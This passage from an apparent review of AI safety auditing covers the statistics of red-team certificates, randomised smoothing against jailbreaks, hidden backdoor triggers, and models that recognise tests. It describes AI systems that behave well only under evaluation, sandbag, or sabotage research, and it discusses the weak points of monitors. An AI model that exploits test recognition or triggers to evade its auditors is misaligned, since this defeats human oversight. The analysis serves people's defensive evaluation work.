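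These rates also determine what kind of certificate a search could support. Suppose an auditor certifies a model after two independent searches fail. If q1 is 90 per cent, an unsafe model passes 1 per cent of the time, so α is 1 per cent whatever q0 is. But if q0 is 85 per cent, an acceptable model passes only 2.25 per cent of the time. If half of all models are unsafe, about 31 per cent of the certified ones will then be unsafe. If q0 were 10 per cent instead, only about 1 per cent of them would be.

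The two searches must be independent for this to work. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each after reading the last reply, has run one search. Counting it as 100 searches would inflate a ninefold change in the odds to a factor of 9^100. Kaur requires each repetition to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Even then, two experts who know the same tricks may miss the same failure.

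Auditors rarely know either rate. To measure q1, they need a reference model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that q1 is at least 90 per cent for one reference model, a red team would have to break it in 29 searches out of 29. The result might still not apply to the model under test, whose faults may be harder to find.

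Measuring q0 is even harder, because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. But an upper limit on q0 is enough for a cautious estimate. If q1 is 90 per cent and q0 is at most 50 per cent, a failed search divides the odds by at least five.

"Unsafe" must also be defined as something the search could find. If one bad prompt among 10^50 is enough to call a model unsafe, q1 may be close to zero for some unsafe models, and a failed search is then almost no evidence that the model isn't one of them. The two-system argument applies here too, with a search in place of a list of tests.

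In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) protected Llama 3 8B with each of four defences and tested it on 50 harmful requests. When they had developed the attacks against the unprotected model, the protected versions refused 98 to 100 per cent of the time. When they developed the attacks against the complete protected system, the refusal rate was zero for all four defences. An auditor who had used only the first set of attacks would have concluded that all four defences worked almost perfectly. The researchers counted any answer without certain standard phrases as a failure to refuse, so some of those answers may have been harmless.

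A mistake in the search software can have the same effect. In one comparison, a technical mismatch reduced the success rate from 88 to 9 per cent.

The stronger search did much worse against defences that randomly alter the input, and Llama 3 8B still refused 64 to 82 per cent of the time. Randomness can prevent a search from finding failures that exist, so Chen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that those defences are strong. They therefore looked for a guarantee that does not depend on any search.

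### A vote over altered inputs

Randomised smoothing is the main way of using random sampling to support a claim about every input in a region. It replaces the original model with a system that runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and gives the most common answer.

Suppose a detector labels requests as harmful or harmless. The smoothed version makes many copies of a request, hides each word in each copy with probability 90 per cent, and runs the detector on what remains. If an attacker replaces two words of a harmful request, both are hidden in 81 per cent of copies (0.9 × 0.9). In those copies the detector receives the same input as it would have without the attack, so the attacker can influence only the other 19 per cent.

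More generally, let m be the probability of hiding each word, v the share of copies of the original request that the detector flags, and d the number of replaced words. The share it flags after the attack is at least

v − (1 − m^d).

The smoothed detector's verdict cannot change as long as this is above one half.

An auditor can estimate v by sampling. If the detector flags 960 of 1,000 random copies, v is at least 94.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With five replaced words, m^5 is 59 per cent, so the detector still flags at least 53.8 per cent of copies. This certifies the detector against every possible replacement of up to five words. With six replaced words, the bound falls to 47.9 per cent and the certificate fails.

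The two-system argument does not rule this out, because neighbouring inputs now share most of their altered copies. A sample of one request's copies is therefore evidence about every request that differs from it by a few words. A detector can still misjudge one exact wording, but the error affects too few of the copies to change the vote.

The standard form of the guarantee comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who worked with images. Their system adds random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the original classifier gives the winning label to a share v of the noisy copies, the vote stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

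R = σ · Φ⁻¹(v).

A share v of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(v) standard deviations above the mean. Φ⁻¹(v) is 1.28 when v is 90 per cent and 2.33 when v is 99 per cent. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values.

Of all classifiers with a given v, the easiest to fool is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of size r reduces the winning share from v to Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − r/σ), which is above one half whenever r is less than R. The winning share of any other classifier with the same v stays at least as high, so the proof requires no assumption about the network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that an auditor who knows only v cannot certify a larger distance.

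"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" sampled 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if every copy gets the same label, this certifies the label only against changes of size up to about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to about 4.3σ. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was correct on 67 per cent of images. It was both correct and certified against every change of size up to 0.5 on 49 per cent of images. A change of that size is enough to alter one pixel value by half of its full range. For changes of size up to 2, the best classifier was correct and certified on 19 per cent of images.

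The certificate describes the exact vote over all possible noise, which a deployed system can only estimate. To avoid wrong answers, the system gives no answer when the vote is too close. It gave no answer for 12 per cent of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, and for 1 per cent when it used 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified distance could make this happen more often by bringing the vote close to a tie.

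### Certified detectors for language models

Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to safety detectors, language models instructed to label requests as safe or unsafe. Their system hides each token with probability 10 per cent, or replaces it with a random one. Another model then tries to restore the text before the detector labels it. They sampled a million altered copies of each of 50 harmful requests. All the experiments together took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

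The table gives the average number of token replacements, anywhere in the request, that they could certify.

| Detector | Hidden tokens | Randomly replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 480 billion ways to replace two tokens in a 20-token request. A million samples are enough to cover them all.

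In another setting, the system added padding to the end of each request, kept the first ten tokens unchanged and altered each later token, including the padding, with probability 25 per cent. The certificates for Llama 3 8B then covered an average of 6.57 token replacements after the first ten tokens when the system hid tokens, and 6.41 when it substituted random ones. They do not cover arbitrary text that an attacker adds.

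These detectors flag a request if they label more than 0.0046 per cent of its altered copies (about one in 22,000) as unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. The threshold has to be this low because the system hides so few tokens. If m is 10 per cent, an attacker who replaces one token can influence 90 per cent of the copies, so even a detector that flags every copy of the original request might flag only 10 per cent after the attack. With two replacements this falls to 1 per cent, and with five to 0.001 per cent, which is below the threshold. No number of samples could therefore certify five replacements at this value of m. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the results with a threshold of 10 or 50 per cent, the average certified number was zero.

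The low threshold makes false alarms more likely, since the system blocks a harmless request if the detector mislabels more than one altered copy in 22,000. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts for which the detector had flagged none of 100,000 copies. They point out that this does not establish the false alarm rate for other prompts. Using the detector would also take a lot of computation. If its true flagging rate for a request were exactly at the threshold, the system would have to check about 65,000 copies to have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one flag.

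Each certificate has its own 1 per cent chance of error and covers only one request and its near neighbours. The 50 certificates guarantee nothing about a harmful request on another subject.

A majority vote needs a detector that still works when much more of the text is missing. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model for this in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Their system leaves the operator's instructions intact, keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens from the user's message and takes a majority vote. They report that the system reduced the success rate of one class of attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests.

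That result is for known attacks, and the paper's formula for the certificate is too lenient. Let K be the probability that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens. By the same argument as for hidden words, a majority is safe only if v is greater than 1.5 − K. With two possible labels, the paper's condition requires only that v be greater than 1 − K. Suppose a message has three words, the system keeps one at random, and two of the three lead to a refusal when seen alone. For one replacement, v and K are both 2/3, so the paper's condition certifies the message. But an attacker can replace one of the two words that lead to a refusal, leaving only one, and this changes the majority.

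Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attacker. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that alters characters, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates decline gradually as more characters change, and proposes the weaker assumption that attacks usually fail past that number. The resulting bound could be useful against attacks like those tested, but it does not cover every input within a given distance.

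### Edits and meaning

Smoothing certifies the altered system, so a developer who certifies a smoothed detector but deploys the original has no guarantee. The certificate also does not cover the model that answers the requests, and smoothing would be much less useful for that model. With 10 per cent of tokens hidden and two replaced, the method could guarantee the safety of at most 1 per cent of answers.

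A more basic problem is that the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. "How do I hack into a corporate network?" and "How do I log into a corporate network?" differ by one word, but only the first is a request for help with a crime. Translating the harmful question into French changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. A certificate that allows two word replacements in the harmful question therefore covers the harmless one but not the translation. The certificates of Chen and colleagues also exclude insertions and deletions, so even one added word can put a request outside the certified region.

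A certificate that covered more token replacements would not necessarily be better. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens an attacker could replace in each harmful request before it might become harmless. The average was only 2.12, barely more than the 2.02 they certified for GPT-4o. A detector certified beyond that point would also have to flag some requests that had become harmless.

They suggest that future methods should measure distance by meaning and alter important words differently from unimportant ones. *CluCERT* (2025) takes a step in this direction by filtering the input down to what is meant to be the core of the message, then calculating the certified distance on that. To certify every rewording of a request, however, an auditor would need a formal definition of which texts have the same meaning, and a way of randomly altering texts that makes those with the same meaning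 look alike to the detector.

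## Hidden triggers and models that recognise tests

Suppose a large customer's software adds the same unusual line to every prompt it sends to a model, and the model gives harmful answers whenever a prompt contains that line and never otherwise. This line, the trigger, appears in a tenth of all the model's requests in deployment (b = 0.1) but in only one in 100,000 test prompts (a = 10⁻⁵). The model fails on a tenth of its requests even though nobody is attacking it, and an auditor who samples from the test distribution will probably never find out.

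### What random tests miss

Model A has no trigger, and model B gives the same answers as A except when the trigger is present. The loss gap L is how much worse B's answers are than A's on trigger inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If B always fails on them and A never does, L is 1. Risk in use is the average loss over inputs in use, so B's risk is higher than A's by bL, where b is the share of those inputs that contain the trigger.

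The auditor runs n random tests and has to estimate the risk in use.

1. With probability (1 − a)^n, none of the tests contains the trigger. The results are then the same for A and B.
2. The auditor has to give the same estimate for both models in that case. Their risks differ by bL, so the error for A and the error for B add up to at least bL.
3. Over all possible samples, the two average errors therefore add up to at least bL(1 − a)^n, and the larger one is at least half of that.

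Srivastava states a bound half as large. For any method of estimation, the average error for at least one of the two models is at least

(bL/4)(1 − a)^n.

The published proof loses a factor of two because it uses only whether the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks. The table gives this bound for the customer's trigger, with L = 1.

| Random tests | Chance that none contains the trigger | Average error in the worse case, at least |
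|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 300,000 | 5.0% | 0.1 percentage points |

Under the stronger version of the argument, the error after 10,000 tests is at least 4.5 percentage points. An auditor who ran no tests and always answered "5 per cent" would be off by 5 points for either model, so the 10,000 tests reduce the error by at most half a point.

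The usual certificate is still correct, because B's failure rate on the test distribution is 0.001 per cent and the auditor certifies only that it is at most 0.03 per cent after 10,000 tests without a failure. If B failed on only a tenth of trigger inputs, its risk in use would be a tenth as high, but the auditor would need ten times as many tests to see a failure.

### When the auditor chooses the prompts

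An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can test it directly, as with the self-driving car in snow. The harder case is a trigger that nobody has thought of. Srivastava models this by putting each possible input in the trigger set at random with probability a. No prompt is then a better guess than any other, so n prompts have at most an na chance of including a trigger, however cleverly the auditor picks them. The average error in the worst case is at least

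(aL/4)(1 − na).

If use is spread over many more inputs than the auditor can try, a set that contains a random share a of all inputs also contains about that share of the inputs in use. B's risk then exceeds A's by only about aL, which is why this bound depends on a instead of b. With the same a and n as before, the bound is about 0.0002 percentage points, and an auditor could safely ignore a trigger that rare.

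Srivastava's first abstract, posted on 19 February 2026, gave a much larger bound for adaptive testers, bL/16, or 0.6 percentage points in the example. In the full text, dated a day later, Srivastava explains that randomly chosen triggers cannot be much more common in use than in testing. The smaller bound is therefore the one to rely on.

An adaptive tester can miss a trigger that is common in use if the trigger depends on something the tester cannot guess, such as a secret code that the customer's software supplies. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient tester can detect. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues also prove, in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, that even unlimited queries cannot certify that a model will stay aligned after one more training step.

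### Models that behave well only in tests

The trigger could also be any sign that the model is in real use. If a model can always tell real use from a test, a is 0 and b is 1. The factor (1 − a)^n is then 1 for every n, so no number of recognisable tests reduces the error.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a paper also listed under the title *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, uses this possibility to argue that tests cannot identify a model's disposition. The argument has these premises:

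- **Coverage.** Alignment concerns how a model behaves in every situation, and tests cover only some situations.
- **Recognition.** A model may behave differently when it sees signs of testing.
- **Rivals.** Models with different dispositions can behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere.

Passing the tests shows only that a model belongs to the set of models that would pass them. That set may include both a model that is safe everywhere and one that is safe only in tests.

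A simulated example shows how much failure rates can differ between testing and use. Agents have to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always mark the safe path, but in use they are missing half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when there are many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009 per cent of runs and the second in 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48.4 per cent.

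The coverage premise is partly a matter of definition, but it fits what people usually mean. Someone who says a model has no tendency to sabotage research normally means that it would not sabotage research even if nobody were checking. An auditor cannot observe that situation in a test the model recognises.

To support the recognition premise, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 1,500 examples. It learned to print a "refuse" label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announced deployment. With those exact system prompts, the model printed the right label for every new request. With reworded system prompts, it printed the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two-thirds of cases. It printed "comply" for only one of the 1,440 reworded prompts that indicated deployment.

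The experiment shows that someone can easily train such a switch into a model. But this model had learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to tests in general, and an auditor who reworded the system prompt would have noticed something odd. The labels were also only a proxy for behaviour, since the model never had to act on a harmful request.

The proof relies mainly on the premise about rivals, as the two-system argument does, and its conclusion would follow even if neither model could recognise a test. Recognition matters because it allows the difference to be large. A model that recognises tests could fail on most real requests and never in a test, whereas a model that cannot recognise them and often fails in use will also fail often on a random sample of similar prompts.

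### Replies to the argument

A model that misbehaves only outside tests is logically possible, but how confident clean tests can make an auditor depends on how likely training is to produce one. Suppose an auditor starts out 90 per cent sure that a model is safe, with a 9 per cent chance that it misbehaves openly and a 1 per cent chance that it misbehaves only outside tests. Enough clean tests practically rule out open misbehaviour and raise the auditor's confidence that the model is safe to 98.9 per cent. The other 1.1 per cent is the chance that it misbehaves only outside tests, and further tests of the same kind cannot lower it.

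Santos-Grueiro notes that 1,500 examples were enough to produce a model that behaves conditionally, in reply to the objection that training might favour a simpler model that behaves the same way everywhere. This shows that training can produce conditional models when someone aims for them, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training does. Nobody has a reliable figure for that, and an auditor who assumes one in a million will reach a very different conclusion from one who assumes one in ten.

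Another reply is to use tests that the model cannot recognise. Let I be the information that a model's input carries about whether it comes from testing or use, when both are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that

difference between the failure rates in testing and in use ≤ √(2I),

where I is in natural units (one bit is about 0.69). The model's behaviour can depend on the setting only through what the model sees, so it cannot differ much if the inputs reveal almost nothing. The condition is demanding, however. If an input reveals a thousandth of a bit, the bound still allows a difference of 3.7 percentage points. To limit the difference to 0.1 points, the input must reveal less than a millionth of a bit.

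As with total variation distance, an auditor cannot put an upper limit on I by trying a few detectors. In Deployment Simulation, a copy of GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. This is good evidence only that the replayed conversations are not easy to recognise as tests.

An auditor could skip the tests and judge a random sample of real conversations after release. Some may favour this because they think only behaviour in use matters, so a disposition that never appears there is harmless. If 2,995 sampled conversations contain no failures, the failure rate in use is at most 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, whether or not the model can recognise tests. This method works well for failures that are common and reversible, but badly if a single failure would be a disaster or if the occasion for it has not yet arisen. For example, a model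 might sabotage research only when left in sole charge of an important project, and a sample of last month's conversations may contain no such case.

These replies limit what the argument shows, but none of them refutes Santos-Grueiro's claim that test results alone cannot establish a model's disposition. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that a well-behaved model is probably deceptive, or that testing is useless. How much this limit on testing matters for a particular model depends partly on how well the model can recognise tests.

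### How well current models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about which kind each record was. Each record's score was the share of the model's answers that said "test".

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random test gets a higher score than a random record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the models tested, the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than its predecessors. Four models whose weights anyone can download scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

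An AUROC of 0.89 means that, at some cut-off, the share of tests that Opus 4.6 flags is at least 53 percentage points higher than the share of real records it flags. The total variation distance between the two kinds of input is therefore probably at least about 53 per cent. In principle, a model with the same ability could pass all such tests and still fail on about half of the real tasks.

Some of this success may come from differences in subject matter. About three-quarters of the tests were chats, many of them short questions and answers, while a large share of the real records were coding sessions. A model could do fairly well just by labelling quiz questions as tests. The real records also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

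How often a model appears to recognise tests also depends on the wording of the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind tasks from two realistic benchmarks, it classified at most 5 per cent of them as tests. When they asked where the same tasks came from, the figure was over 89 per cent. GPT-5.4 apparently classified the tasks as practical but also recognised that they came from a benchmark. Li and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the data to choose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. Using a fixed set of questions lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

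They also found that whether models took a record for a test depended partly on which model had written it. Six models judged records of real use written by the same six, and the writer's identity explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. All six judged Claude Opus 4.5's records to be the most like real use. The effect persisted when the judging model rewrote up to nine messages at the end of the record. This may be a weakness of replayed conversations, since an older model's style may remain visible in the earlier messages. The experiment does not show that a new model would treat that style as a sign of testing.

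All these scores describe what models can do when asked directly. A model might never consider the question while working on a task. It might also hide its ability, which would make the score too low. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

### Recognition and behaviour in open models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 500 chat records, 24 models recognised tests better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

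Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. In a further experiment with 5,733 prompts, the researchers varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual messages. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing. It correctly labelled over 90 per cent of the tests that looked like benchmark questions, but it also labelled almost all the real requests in that format as tests.

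Nayan and colleagues also examined whether models behave differently when a prompt contains signs of a test. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, presenting each request several times with different introductions, and had a language model judge the answers.

| Introduction | Average share of harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

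Telling these models that the situation was real made them answer fewer harmful requests. If they behaved well only when they thought someone was testing them, it should have made them answer more. The experiment is weak evidence about more capable models, which may not believe such a statement, but it shows that models can behave differently under test and real framings without trying to deceive the tester.

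Calling the situation hypothetical had the opposite effect in some models. It raised Qwen2 7B's rate of answering harmful requests by 30 percentage points. Many tests use invented scenarios, so they may overstate how often such a model would cause harm in use.

Across the 37 models, only one of the 15 correlations between the study's measures of test recognition was significant: models that were better at recognising tests in chat records were less affected by how a harmful request was framed. An auditor therefore cannot use a single recognition score to measure how far a model's test results will differ from its behaviour in use.

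### What internal access adds

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. An ideal probe would detect when a hidden trigger has switched the model to its other behaviour, even if the answer looked normal. The quality of a probe, γ, is the share of trigger inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus 1. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and one that guesses at random has a γ of 0.

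Srivastava proposes using a probe to estimate risk in use. The auditor first runs it on inputs from use and corrects the share flagged for the probe's known errors. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. It will then flag 10 per cent of inputs if none contains the trigger, and 18 per cent if a tenth do. The auditor next uses judged answers from the test distribution to estimate how often the model fails with and without the trigger, and combines the results. According to the theorem, an estimate within ε of the true risk, with error chance α, takes

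(18/(γ²ε²)) · ln(12/α)

inputs from use and as many from testing. With a γ of 0.8, an ε of one percentage point and an α of 5 per cent, that is about 1.5 million of each.

An auditor who can judge the answers to inputs from real use does not need the probe, because by Hoeffding's inequality 18,445 such inputs, drawn at random, are enough for the same accuracy and confidence. The method could help only if the auditor can run a probe on users' conversations but cannot judge the answers, perhaps for privacy reasons.

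The theorem's proof also contains an error. Suppose a tenth of test inputs contain the trigger, and the model always fails on those and never on others. With the probe just described, half of all flagged inputs are false alarms. Srivastava's correction does not account for this proportion and estimates the failure rate on trigger inputs as 56 per cent, when the true rate is 100 per cent.

A better correction would not fix the bound, because the formula does not depend on a. If a is 10⁻⁵, the 1.5 million test inputs contain about 15 with the trigger, among about 150,000 false alarms. If a is 0, they contain none, so the auditor learns nothing about how the model behaves when the trigger is present. A probe may detect that something has switched on, but the auditor still has to observe what the model then does.

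The auditor also has to know how accurate the probe is. With a γ of 0.8, if the auditor's figure for the share of ordinary inputs that the probe passes is one percentage point too high, the estimated share of triggers rises by 1.25 points. Measuring how many trigger inputs the probe catches requires examples of them, which nobody has for an unknown trigger. Researchers can plant their own triggers and test the probe on those, but a trigger that arose in training may look different inside the network.

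A probe for test recognition is easier to validate, because the auditor knows which inputs come from tests. Nayan and colleagues trained such probes and tried them on reworded questions. Rewording cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The network therefore still held information about the setting, and an auditor who relied on its answers would have underestimated what it could recognise.

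The same study altered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates tests from real use. Pushing them towards "real use" reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "test" increased it by the same amount. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. An auditor could use this technique to see how a model behaves when its activations indicate real use. But the result would be evidence about the altered model, and the alteration might have other effects.

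Developers increasingly want such tools because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on methods that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

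METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, was similarly cautious in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

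METR's reason for agreeing does not depend on knowing the models' dispositions, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its dispositions. But developers also use tests to measure abilities, and a model that recognises such a test could deliberately do badly. The argument also weakens as models become more capable.
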